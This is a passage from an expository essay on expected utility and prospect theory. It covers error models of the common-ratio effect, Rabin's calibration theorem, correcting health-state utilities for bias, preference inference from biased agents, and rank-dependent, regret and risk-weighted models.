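With β = 27.7, this person takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first question but only 59% of the time in the second. If the errors are independent, the common-ratio combination appears 33% of the time and its opposite 12%. This happens even though the person has expected-utility preferences throughout, because dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in utility by four, which makes errors more likely.

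In 1979, however, the share choosing the safer option fell from 80% to 35%. The logit rule always gives the better option a probability above 50%, so one person's probability of choosing the safer option cannot cross 50% between the two questions. The share in a mixed group can. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two thirds of a population prefer the safer option in both questions and one third prefer the riskier one. If those who prefer the safer option make no errors in the first question but guess at random in the second, and the rest never make errors, the share choosing the safer option falls from two thirds to one third.

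The same calculation shows how large a drop error can produce. If everyone errs at least as often in the second question as in the first, as the logit rule implies, a group that starts at 80% can't fall below 40%. If some people may err more in the first question, the limit is 30%. The 1979 result lies between these limits, close enough to 40% that sampling error might explain the difference. But reaching either limit requires an odd population, in which some people guess at random on a question that others never get wrong.

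The explanation also depends on where the error enters. The logit rule adds it to the value of a whole lottery. In 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different model, in which the utility function itself varies from moment to moment and the person follows the current one exactly. Dividing both chances by four then leaves the ranking unchanged under every possible utility function, so a share of 80% has to stay at 80%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, consider this the more faithful way to add randomness to expected utility. They point out that when independent noise is added to each lottery's value, a person's preferences at any given moment almost certainly violate the independence axiom, and the person will sometimes pick a dominated option. If they are right, explaining the common-ratio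 effect with this kind of noise means giving up that axiom.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

In the published version of their paper, McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate preference from error by asking people for valuations. With the 1979 sums, they would ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and what amount, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility requires the same answer M to both questions, because u(M) = 0.8 × u(4,000) and 0.25 × u(M) = 0.2 × u(4,000) are equivalent. On the 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts about 2,270 for the first and 3,535 for the second. Random error would move each answer up or down, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the second answer higher most of the time.

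McGranaghan and colleagues ran the experiment online with 900 participants and found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same participants ordinary paired choices and showed how error could produce a common-ratio effect in those choices, even among people whose valuations showed no such preference.

This is probably the best evidence for the error view, though it does not show that people follow expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that the valuations varied substantially between individuals, and that a person's valuations helped to predict whether they would show the effect in choices. Pure error would not carry over from one task to another. Some people may depart from expected utility in one direction and some in the other, so that the average shows no departure. In the 2022 appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that their data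 are inconsistent with expected utility plus the independent, identically distributed errors that the logit rule assumes.

Averages of valuations can also mislead. Suppose that u(x) = √x and the prize is $100. An 80% chance of the prize has an expected utility of 8, so the correct answer to both questions is $64. If the person misjudges the utility of the lottery by 0.5, upward or downward with equal probability, then √M in the first question is 8.5 or 7.5, and the average answer is $64.25. In the second question, the person has to divide by 0.25 to find √M, so the error of 0.5 becomes an error of 2. The answers are then $100 and $36, which average $68. The gap between the averages looks like a common-ratio preference, though the person has none. McGranaghan and colleagues recognize this bias, which arguably strengthens their result because it favors the effect they failed to find. Echenique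 and Tserenjigmid are more critical. They prove that someone with expected-utility preferences can produce any pair of average valuations, depending on the curvature of u and the size of the errors in each question. Counting the people whose second answer is higher than their first avoids the problem of curvature, but requires assumptions about how the errors in the two questions are related.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to test whether the majority choice reverses between the two questions. It never should for one person who follows expected utility with symmetric errors. They applied this test to 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues had collected from 39 articles for *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023). The majority reversed in the common-ratio direction in 41% of the designs and in the opposite direction in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice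 data, both figures were 10%.

The sums and probabilities in the questions may explain the contrast. Older experiments mostly offered a choice between a gamble and a sure amount close to its average payout, where preferences are easiest to reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person with prospect-theory preferences facing 3,645 combinations of sums and probabilities, and the common-ratio reversal appeared in 383 of them, or 10.5%. A rate of 10% is therefore about what prospect theory would predict for questions chosen without regard to the effect. But the theory would not predict the equally common reversals in the other direction, because all the remaining choices in the simulation agreed with expected utility.

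The majority test can wrongly reject expected utility, as it would for the imaginary population of two thirds and one third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test lenient enough to accept such cases would accept nearly everything. In 10,000 simulated experiments on people who followed prospect theory with random error, the lenient test rejected expected utility 3 times and the majority test rejected it 9,727 times.

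In a later paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues map preferences over a wide range of sums and probabilities and report regularities that conflict with the leading non-expected-utility models. Instead of returning to expected utility, they propose a new model based on what they call upside potential.

### Small bets and large ones

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that seemingly slight caution about small bets can have implausible implications under expected utility. If someone maximizes the expected utility of total wealth, and at every level of wealth turns down a coin toss between losing $10 and winning $11, they must also turn down a coin toss that could cost them $100, however large the prize.

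Rabin's calibration theorem covers bets of any size, but a short calculation in steps of $11 shows why it holds. The calculation assumes that the utility function never curves upward.

- Turning down the bet means that the next $11 would add no more utility than the last $10 did.
- Because u never curves upward, the last $10 added at most 10/11 as much utility as the last $11.
- Each $11 step is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the step below it.

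If the step just below the person's present wealth is worth 1, the steps above it are worth at most 10/11, then (10/11)², and so on, which add up to no more than 10 however many there are. The steps below are worth at least 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. A loss of $99 takes away nine of these, worth at least about 13.6 in total. Because this is more than 10, the person would turn down a bet with an even chance of losing $99 or winning a prize, however large the prize.

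The theorem does not require that someone refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, which few people would do. Under expected utility, someone who refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 whenever they have less than $300,000 must, at $290,000, also refuse a coin toss between losing $2,000 and winning $12 million.

Under expected utility, someone who is clearly averse to small risks must be extremely cautious about large ones. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the theory implies that people should be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. Adding random error does not reconcile this prediction with people's choices. With a nearly straight utility curve, a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $150 is well worth taking, and the logit rule predicts that people will accept it more than half the time. But the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992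 experiment wanted a prize of at least $202 to risk losing $100.

One reply is that people may judge each bet apart from their wealth. The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj argue that the axioms of expected utility do not specify what the outcomes are, so u can apply to the income from a bet. Refusing small bets then reveals only the shape of u near zero, and Rabin's conclusion about large bets no longer follows. The reply works, but it makes the view much less simple. A person who evaluates changes instead of totals has a reference point, the assumption that most clearly separates prospect theory from the usual economic model. An analyst would also need to know how the person divides life into separate bets.

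### A curvature that changes with the odds

A utility function fitted at one probability can also fail at another, even when the stakes are the same. Suppose a person's value function is linear, so that $20 is worth twice as much as $10, but the person weights probabilities according to the 1992 formula. An analyst who assumes expected utility asks for this person's certainty equivalent for a chance p of winning $100 and fits the function u(x) = (x/100)^a. The utility of the certainty equivalent must equal p, so a = ln p / ln(certainty equivalent/100).

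| Chance of winning $100 | Certainty equivalent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.63 | 1.37 |
| 50% | $42.06 | 0.80 |
| 90% | $71.17 | 0.31 |

The exponent of the person's value function is 1 in every row. The analyst would conclude from the 90% lottery alone that extra money quickly loses value for this person, and would predict a certainty equivalent of 6 cents for a 10% chance of $100, when the person's certainty equivalent is almost $19. The analyst would conclude from the 10% lottery that each extra dollar matters more to the person than the one before.

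Adding a logit error term does not help. If a person's choices are noisy but centered on the certainty equivalents in the table, the person will usually take a sure $80 over a 90% chance of $100, and a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $10. With a power utility function, the first preference requires an exponent below 0.47 and the second requires one above 1. Whatever exponent the analyst picks, the model will predict the wrong option as more likely in at least one of these choices. Lowering β moves the predictions closer to 50% but never across it. A fitting procedure will still tend to lower β, because confident wrong predictions worsen the fit more than wrong predictions near 50%. The resulting exponent describes none of the person's choices well, and the low β makes a consistent person look erratic. A more flexible utility curve could match all three lotteries for $100, but it would fail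 when the prize changed.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid also consider a different kind of error, in which people misperceive the probabilities themselves and respond to p plus a random disturbance. If the disturbance is symmetric around zero, majority choices still agree with expected utility. To imitate the 1992 weighting function, the disturbance would have to raise small probabilities and lower large ones on average. Echenique and Tserenjigmid classify errors biased in this way as a systematic departure from expected utility.

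## The view that choices should be corrected for bias

If people's answers are systematically biased, an analyst who knows the direction and size of the bias can try to correct for it. Health economists have developed this idea in the most detail, because they have to assign numerical values to states of health and their methods for doing so give conflicting results.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, point out that decision analysts traditionally used expected utility both to calculate the best decision and to measure the utilities that go into the calculation. Analysts measured those utilities by assuming that people answer questions about gambles as the theory prescribes. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose keeping expected utility for the calculation but measuring utilities with prospect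 theory, which describes people's answers better. The analyst then drops loss aversion and probability weighting, and calculates the best decision from the measured utilities and the true probabilities.

As Sugden notes, Bleichrodt and colleagues blame inconsistent answers on the measuring instruments, not on irrationality, and would rather have an interviewer go back over those answers with the person. They offer the correction for cases where that is impossible, such as a large survey.

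### Correcting the standard gamble

Suppose a patient considers life with chronic back pain exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of immediate death. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory implies that life with back pain has a utility of 0.90.

Probability weighting alone would lower this figure. If the patient treats death as the starting point and full health as a gain, the gamble is worth w⁺(0.9), which is 0.71 using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. Wakker and Stiggelbout had already proposed using rank-dependent utility to correct the standard gamble, which they thought overstated the utilities of impaired health.

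Bleichrodt and colleagues add loss aversion. In a standard gamble the sure outcome stays fixed while the interviewer varies the probability, so they assume that the patient takes the sure outcome as the reference point. Write u for the utility of back pain and p for the probability of full health:

- Full health is a gain of 1 − u, with weight w⁺(p).
- Death is a loss of u, with weight w⁻(1 − p), and loss aversion multiplies it by λ.
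- The patient is indifferent when the gain and the loss balance, so w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u.

Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

With p = 0.9, the weights are 0.71 for full health and 0.17 for death. At λ = 2.25, the utility of back pain is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.38), or about 0.65. The same formula turns an answer of 0.99 into 0.91, 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.50 into 0.29. If λ and both weighting parameters equal 1, the formula reduces to u = p, the uncorrected utility.

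The formula also helps to explain why certainty equivalents disagree with probability equivalents. A patient asked for the certainty equivalent of the 90% gamble should name back pain again, but Sugden reports that people usually name something better. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain this by assuming that the patient cannot use a sure outcome as a reference point while still searching for it, and so treats every outcome as a gain over death. The gamble then has a utility of 0.71, so the patient names a state with that utility, which is better than back pain at 0.65. An analyst using expected utility would assign both states a utility of 0.90.

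### What the correction changes

Suppose a surgeon can offer this patient an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, which gives it an expected utility of 0.80. An adviser who gives back pain a utility of 0.90 will advise against the operation, while one who gives it 0.65 will recommend it. The correction leads the adviser to recommend a one-in-five risk of death to someone who has just refused any risk above one in ten. The defence is that the refusal is weak evidence of how bad the pain is, because the patient gives a small chance of death too much weight and also counts death as a loss.

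Health services face the same issue when they set priorities. They commonly measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by the utility of the person's health in that year. Curing the back pain of someone with ten years to live gains 1 quality-adjusted life year if the utility of back pain is 0.90, but 3.5 if it is 0.65. Keeping someone with back pain alive for four more years gains 3.6 at a utility of 0.90 and 2.6 at 0.65. Correcting the utility from 0.90 to 0.65 therefore reverses the order of the two treatments. In general, the correction favours relieving illness over extending the lives of people who are ill.

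### Do the corrected numbers agree?

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested their proposal by measuring utilities with both probability equivalents and certainty equivalents. They report that the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods. They saw this as a sign that the corrected figures were closer to people's true utilities, while conceding that no gold standard exists to check them against. Sugden concludes that the result supports loss aversion as the cause of the discrepancy but can't show that the corrected figures are people's true utilities.

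A later experiment, *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), shows why the distinction matters. It compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life in poor health. Bleichrodt had predicted that loss aversion would inflate both measures, while probability weighting would affect only the standard gamble. Lipman and colleagues asked 99 students to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. They also measured each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and utility for extra years of life, instead of borrowing averages from elsewhere. The table gives the mean utilities for the mildest of the three health states.

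| Correction | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Each student's measured curves | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Standard formulas fitted to each student | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The difference between the methods was no longer statistically significant for any of the three states when the measured curves were used, but it remained significant for all three with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and a power function for utility. Imposing the wrong shape on the curves can therefore leave the discrepancy in place even when an analyst has a person's own data.

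Agreement between methods is also a weak test of accuracy, because changing every answer to 0.5 would make the methods agree. The corrected figures imply that a student would give up about half of the remaining 20 years to avoid a mild health problem, whereas the Dutch national value for the same state is 0.88. Lipman and colleagues suggest that the low values may be due to their young, healthy participants and the framing of the questions, and call for further validation. The answers were also noisy, with 29 students giving one health state a lower value than another that was at least as bad in every respect.

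### Inferring preferences from a biased agent

Some machine learning research applies the same idea to behaviour instead of survey answers. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats departures from the best action as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

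Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a biased planner, then used it in reverse to infer the planner's preferences. The planner can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and can discount hyperbolically. Neither bias is part of prospect theory. In hyperbolic discounting, an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its utility, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the planner prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the planner intends to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 it changes its mind and takes the $100.

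Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequences with agents that walk around a grid looking for a place to eat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vegetarian cafe is worth 20, a donut store is worth 11, and k = 1. The cafe is eight steps away, so it counts as 20/9, or 2.2. The nearest donut store is five steps away, so it counts as 11/6, or 1.8. An agent called Alice therefore sets out for the cafe, but her route passes a second donut store. When she is one step from that store and three steps from the cafe, the donuts count as 5.5 and the cafe as 5, so she goes in for donuts. Alice is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, foresees that she would change her mind too, so she takes a slightly longer route that avoids the temptation.

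The program infers preferences as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did, by comparing how probable each candidate makes the observed path. Each candidate is a whole agent with its own utilities, beliefs, degree of impatience and level of random noise, and is either naive or sophisticated. Alice's path is a poor route to either kind of restaurant, since she passed up a closer donut store. It makes sense only if she is very erratic, or if she is naive and values the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

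Beth's path may still fit more than one explanation. If a noodle shop on her route was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, in which case her detour had nothing to do with temptation. The program assigns a probability to each explanation, whereas Bleichrodt and colleagues' formula gives a single corrected number.

In another example, an agent chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a model without hyperbolic discounting yielded a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is close to the program's figure but also compatible with an even split.

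Their other experiments show how much such judgements depend on background knowledge. When 120 people had seen the agent choose the cafe and knew that it had accurate beliefs, they rated temptation as the best explanation of the paths that Alice and Beth took. Without that background, people more often suggested that the agent was misinformed or preferred one donut store to the other. All these experiments compare the program's inferences with people's judgements rather than with the agent's actual preferences, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

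### Who decides what counts as bias

A false belief about whether a restaurant is open is clearly a mistake, but it is less clear whether impatience is one. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as the agent's real preferences, which makes sense for a smoker who wants to quit but less sense for someone content to live for today. Data on choices cannot settle whether impatience is a mistake without further assumptions about what people value.

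Each parameter of prospect theory could reflect either an error or something the person cares about. Probability weighting looks like an error, because a 10% risk of death is a 10% risk however large it seems. Loss aversion is more debatable, because if losing something feels worse than never having had it, λ describes part of what the person cares about. Bleichrodt and colleagues limit their correction to cases where the difference between gain and loss depends only on the question's wording. For example, the possible outcomes for the patient with back pain are pain, health or death, whichever one the interviewer holds fixed.

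The decision has large practical effects. The next table shows when an adviser would recommend surgery to the same patient, whose utility for back pain is 0.65, under different definitions of bias. All calculations use the 1992 estimates.

| What the adviser treats as bias | Lowest chance of success at which the adviser recommends surgery |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| Probability weighting only | 81% |
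| Loss aversion only | 74% |
| Both | 65% |

An adviser who respects the patient's loss aversion would advise against the operation with an 80% chance of success, while one who treats loss aversion as a bias would recommend it.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also treat the curvature of the utility function as a genuine value. Sugden infers that Kahneman and Tversky would not, at least for modest sums of money. He thinks they would class diminishing sensitivity, which gives their value function its curve, as another bias. An analyst could then learn almost nothing about utility from attitudes to small risks. Bleichrodt and colleagues justify their choice partly on the practical ground that they wanted a model with a clear link to expected utility.

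It is also uncertain which reference point people use. If the patient compares everything with full health, back pain and death are both losses, λ cancels out, and the utility of back pain is 1 − w⁻(0.1), or 0.83. That is high enough to rule out the operation again. Stiggelbout and Van Osch tried to identify the reference point by having 45 healthy respondents think aloud as they answered standard gambles about rheumatoid arthritis. According to Lipman and colleagues, studies of this kind suggest that people usually use the sure outcome as their reference point, but some use full health.

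### Average corrections and individual people

The correction to 0.65 relies on estimates from 25 students choosing between sums of money. If someone already follows expected utility, their answer of 0.90 is accurate, and correcting it to 0.65 introduces an error of 0.25.

Such people may be common. In Lipman and colleagues' experiment, the median λ was 2, but a quarter of the students had a λ of 1 or less and another quarter had one above about 3.5. With the 1992 weights, an answer of 0.90 becomes 0.81 at λ = 1 and 0.54 at λ = 3.5. For gains, 42% of the students had a weighting curve that bent the opposite way from Tversky and Kahneman's, so the usual correction for weighting would have made their results worse.

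One reply is to measure each person's biases, which took Lipman and colleagues sessions of about 55 minutes with students. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) took a similar approach in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, measuring loss aversion and the discounting of future years in digital interviews with 150 members of the public. This would be difficult in a national survey. Bleichrodt and colleagues reply that decisions have to be made on whatever data exist, and that leaving the answers uncorrected also relies on an assumption, that nobody is biased. This argument may be reasonable for an average over thousands of respondents, whose individual errors can partly cancel, but it is much weaker as a reason for telling one patient to have surgery.

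### Respecting choices that never conflict

An analyst can also rank options without deciding which choices are biased. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that x is better than y for a person if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person chooses x under one description and y under another, the criterion does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose.

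Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction disagree about the patient with back pain. When the interviewer varies the probability, the patient refuses any gamble with less than a 90% chance of full health. When the interviewer varies the sure outcome instead, the patient's answers imply a threshold of about 85%. Between 85% and 90% the answers conflict, so the criterion gives no ranking. But the patient turns down the operation with an 80% chance of success under either method, so by the criterion it is worse for the patient than living with the pain. The correction resolves the conflict between the methods, but it also recommends this operation, which overrules a choice on which both methods agree.

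Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion, which never overrules anyone, cannot rank every pair of options. A health service with a fixed budget has to choose even where people's answers conflict. The criterion also does not protect people from a mistake they make under every description of the choice.

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements that exclude some choices from the evidence. In 2016, Bernheim proposed counting a choice as mistaken if the person misunderstood the options, given the information available, and would have chosen differently with a correct understanding. This definition works well for a diner who doesn't know that a restaurant is closed. Sugden doubts that it covers probability weighting, because experimenters often state the probabilities and participants clearly know them.

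### The rational agent inside the person

Sugden mainly objects to the idea that there is a true preference to recover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argued that analysts who correct for bias treat each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would have chosen if the shell had not interfered. Sugden and his co-authors see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent.

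Expected utility theory can't identify a person's true preferences, as Sugden explains. Its axioms require a person's preferences to be consistent with one another, but many different sets of preferences meet that requirement, and the axioms don't determine which set is the person's own. Sugden imagines a respondent who leans towards one option under one description and towards the other under a different description. The respondent knows that only the wording has changed, has no firm preference between the options, and sees no need to reconsider either answer. An interviewer can point out that this violates completeness, but doing so won't reveal which option the respondent truly prefers.

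Defenders of correction can reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a corrected preference is one that meets a standard of coherence. This answers the charge of bad psychology, because the analyst makes no claim about hidden mental processes. But if several coherent sets of preferences lie equally close to what a person chose, someone still has to pick one.

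Sugden thinks that Bleichrodt and colleagues' procedure is defensible if the analyst admits to choosing expected utility as the standard. He calls this reading regularisation. A public official has to justify decisions to citizens and so needs a consistent measure of their welfare, even if they feel no duty to be consistent. The official therefore adopts expected utility for public decisions and adjusts people's answers to fit it. The formula still converts the patient's answer of 0.90 to 0.65, but 0.65 is now the official's judgement about how to treat that answer, and the official can no longer present it as the patient's true utility.

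Regularisation also leaves the official free to choose a different adjustment, such as fitting expected utility directly to people's choices, which Sugden mentions. The model would be misspecified, but it might match what they chose more closely than prospect theory with λ and the weighting parameters reset to 1. He would extend the approach to cases where people hand over complex decisions, as when a financial adviser uses a questionnaire about risk to build a consistent portfolio for a client. An official may also use regularised preferences to steer people's private choices, but Sugden insists that the official then admit to paternalism and not claim to be giving people what they really want.

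## The view that the departures are genuine preferences

A patient may know that an operation carries a one-in-ten risk of death and still want that risk to count for more than a tenth of the decision, because they care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about doing well on average. An analyst who corrects the patient's answers for probability weighting would then be treating part of the preferences they set out to measure as a mistake.

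Expected utility theory can't separate caution about risk from valuing extra money less. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss between $100 and nothing. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. The theory gives both of them a curved utility function, although only the bus passenger values the second $50 less than the first. Several models allow for the other person's caution, and each gives up part of the standard theory to do so.

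### Models that weaken the axioms

Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982) gives each outcome the decision weight π that cumulative prospect theory gives a gain, but it has no reference point:

V = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ)

If w(0.5) = 0.4, the worse outcome of a fair coin toss has a weight of 0.6. Economists often call this pessimism, though the person may correctly believe that the coin is fair.

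Rank-dependent utility replaces the independence axiom with a weaker version. If two lotteries share an outcome, replacing it in both with another outcome must not change the preference between them, provided the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Chew and Wakker identify this condition, called comonotonic independence, as the common feature of rank-dependent models. It doesn't apply to the common-consequence pair, because replacing the shared 66% chance of 2,400 with nothing changes the ranking. In the riskier lottery, a 1% chance of nothing becomes part of a 67% chance of nothing.

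Starmer points out a less attractive feature of ranking. If another prize in the lottery is $50, raising a prize from $49 to $51 can change its weight sharply, while raising it from $51 to $5,000 changes its weight only if it overtakes another prize.

Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, kept the weights and dropped the curved utility function:

V = π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ + … + πₙxₙ

Yaari's theory rests on the idea that disliking risk and caring less about each extra dollar are different things, so a model of risk attitudes should keep them separate. It replaces independence with an axiom about mixing payments instead of probabilities, which the Experimental Economics Center (2006) sets out formally. Suppose that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B. If someone averages the payments of each with those of a third lottery, matching the best payments with the best and the worst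 with the worst, the new version of A must still be at least as good as the new version of B. The drawback is that each extra dollar must be worth the same, however many someone has. Someone who would accept a sure $25 in place of a coin toss for $100 must also accept a sure $25 million in place of a coin toss for $100 million.

Gul took a different approach. In Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, an outcome disappoints if it is worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, and disappointing outcomes count 1 + b times as much as others. (Gul's own symbol for b is β.) The value V of a lottery solves

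V = [sum of p × u(x) over the other outcomes + (1 + b) × sum of p × u(x) over the disappointing ones] / [1 + b × chance of disappointment]

V also determines which outcomes are disappointing, so one has to find a value that makes the two sides of the equation equal. With b = 1 and u(x) = x, a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth 50/1.5, or about $33. These settings also produce the common-ratio effect. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200/1.2 = 2,667, so the person chooses a sure 3,000 instead. When both chances are divided by four, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 800/1.8 = 444 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 750/1.75 = 429, so the person chooses the chance of 4,000.

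Gul's model has only one more parameter than expected utility. It gives up independence but keeps betweenness, the rule that a mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both or worse than both. Starmer reports considerable evidence that people violate even this rule.

### When options have no fixed value

All the models so far give each lottery a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, does not. A person who chooses option A and sees that B would have paid more feels regret, and anticipates this when choosing. Let a and b be what the two options pay in a given state of the world, and let M(a, b) be the utility of receiving a while missing out on b. The person chooses A over B if

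sum over states of p × [M(a, b) − M(b, a)] > 0

Large regrets count disproportionately. Missing out on $20 hurts more than twice as much as missing out on $10.

This model gives up transitivity. Suppose that someone draws one of three equally likely tickets, and that the options pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| B | $20 | $10 | $30 |
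| C | $10 | $30 | $20 |

Compared with A, option B pays $10 less on two tickets and $20 more on the third. The single large regret outweighs the two small ones, so the person prefers B to A. By the same reasoning, they prefer C to B and A to C. The three options are identical as lotteries, since each offers an equal chance of $10, $20 and $30. An analyst can't represent these preferences by giving each option its own score.

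Critics object that a trader could charge someone with cyclical preferences a small fee for each swap, until they had their original option back and less money. Loomes and Sugden nevertheless called their model a theory of rational choice. In their view, someone who experiences regret has a reason to take it into account.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person recently expected to get. The value of receiving x after expecting y is

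u(x | y) = m(x) + μ(m(x) − m(y))

where m is ordinary utility and μ multiplies gains by η and losses by η × λ. If the person expected a lottery, the formula averages over everything they might have received.

If m(x) = x, η = 1 and λ = 2, someone who expected a sure $45 values it at 45 and a coin toss between $100 and nothing at 32.5, so they refuse the toss. Someone who expected the toss values it at 25 and the sure $45 at only 12.5, because $45 counts as a loss compared with the $100 they might have won, so they refuse the $45. Both people choose what they expected to get, and each choice is what Kőszegi and Rabin call a personal equilibrium.

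In this model, a person's ranking of lotteries depends on what they expect. While expectations stay fixed, the formula averages over outcomes in the usual way, so independence holds. Independence can fail once expectations adjust to the choice itself.

One can also try to defend such choices without giving up any axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $1 million becomes "nothing, and regret", which has a lower utility than plain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports two worries about this strategy. If an analyst can redescribe outcomes freely, any set of choices satisfies the axioms and the theory becomes trivial. The axioms also require preferences over every combination of outcomes and probabilities, including impossible ones, such as being certain to get nothing and to regret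 having gambled.

### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak set out the fullest case that rational people can weight outcomes by rank in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She calls her theory risk-weighted expected utility. It has a utility function u for the value of outcomes, the person's own probabilities, and a risk function r for how much a chance of doing better counts. For two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one,

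REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

At least the worse outcome is guaranteed, and r determines how much the possible improvement adds to it. With more outcomes, one starts from the worst and adds each improvement, multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

Take u(x) = x and r(p) = p², and a lottery with a 10% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing:

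- The worst outcome is $0, so the starting value is 0.
- The chance of getting at least $50 is 0.5, and r(0.5) = 0.25, which adds 0.25 × 50 = 12.5.
- The chance of getting another $50 on top is 0.1, and r(0.1) = 0.01, which adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

The lottery is worth $13 to this person, although it pays $30 on average. The person gives a probability p of receiving at least a given sum the weight p², which is the chance that two independent draws both reach that sum. They therefore value a lottery at the average of the worse of two draws.

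Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates put the value of the same lottery at $27. Their weighting function overweights the small chance of $100, whereas p² gives it almost no weight. Buchak's theory also allows a risk function with their inverted S-shape, but r(p) = p² describes a consistently cautious person, who would never pay more for a lottery ticket than its average payout.

The mathematics is close to Quiggin's. Buchak adds subjective probabilities, so the theory separates what a person believes from how they weight those beliefs. She also adds an argument that the weighting can be rational.

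Buchak argues that to pursue their ends, people must judge how much they value each outcome and how likely each action is to bring it about. These judgements alone don't settle whether to take a sure moderate good or a chance of a great one. People also need a strategy, which might give priority to guaranteeing something or to keeping open a chance of the best outcome. Expected utility theory prescribes one strategy for everyone, which is to average the values of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Buchak sees no reason why rationality should dictate this strategy, given that it doesn't dictate what people value.

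On her account, r measures how a person structures the pursuit of their ends. It is not a belief, since a cautious person need not think that bad outcomes are likely, and it is not a desire for safety as one more good to be added to the outcomes. An adviser who replaces someone's r(p) = p² with r(p) = p would therefore change how that person pursues their goals, but not the goals themselves.

Buchak's example of trade-offs shows what this means for someone reading values off choices. Suppose that u(x) = x and r(0.5) = 1/3, so that the worse side of a coin toss counts twice as much as the better side. The person is indifferent between these two gambles:

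- $10 on heads and $150 on tails
- $0 on heads and $170 on tails

An extra $10 on heads makes up for losing $20 on tails, because heads is the worse side. If the person instead compares $110 on heads and $50 on tails with $100 on heads and $70 on tails, heads is the better side, so the extra $10 no longer makes up for losing $20 on tails, and the person prefers the second gamble. An expected-utility theorist would attribute such a change to the values of the sums involved. Buchak replaces the standard axiom with a weaker condition, on which trade-offs reveal differences in utility only between gambles that rank heads and tails in the same order.

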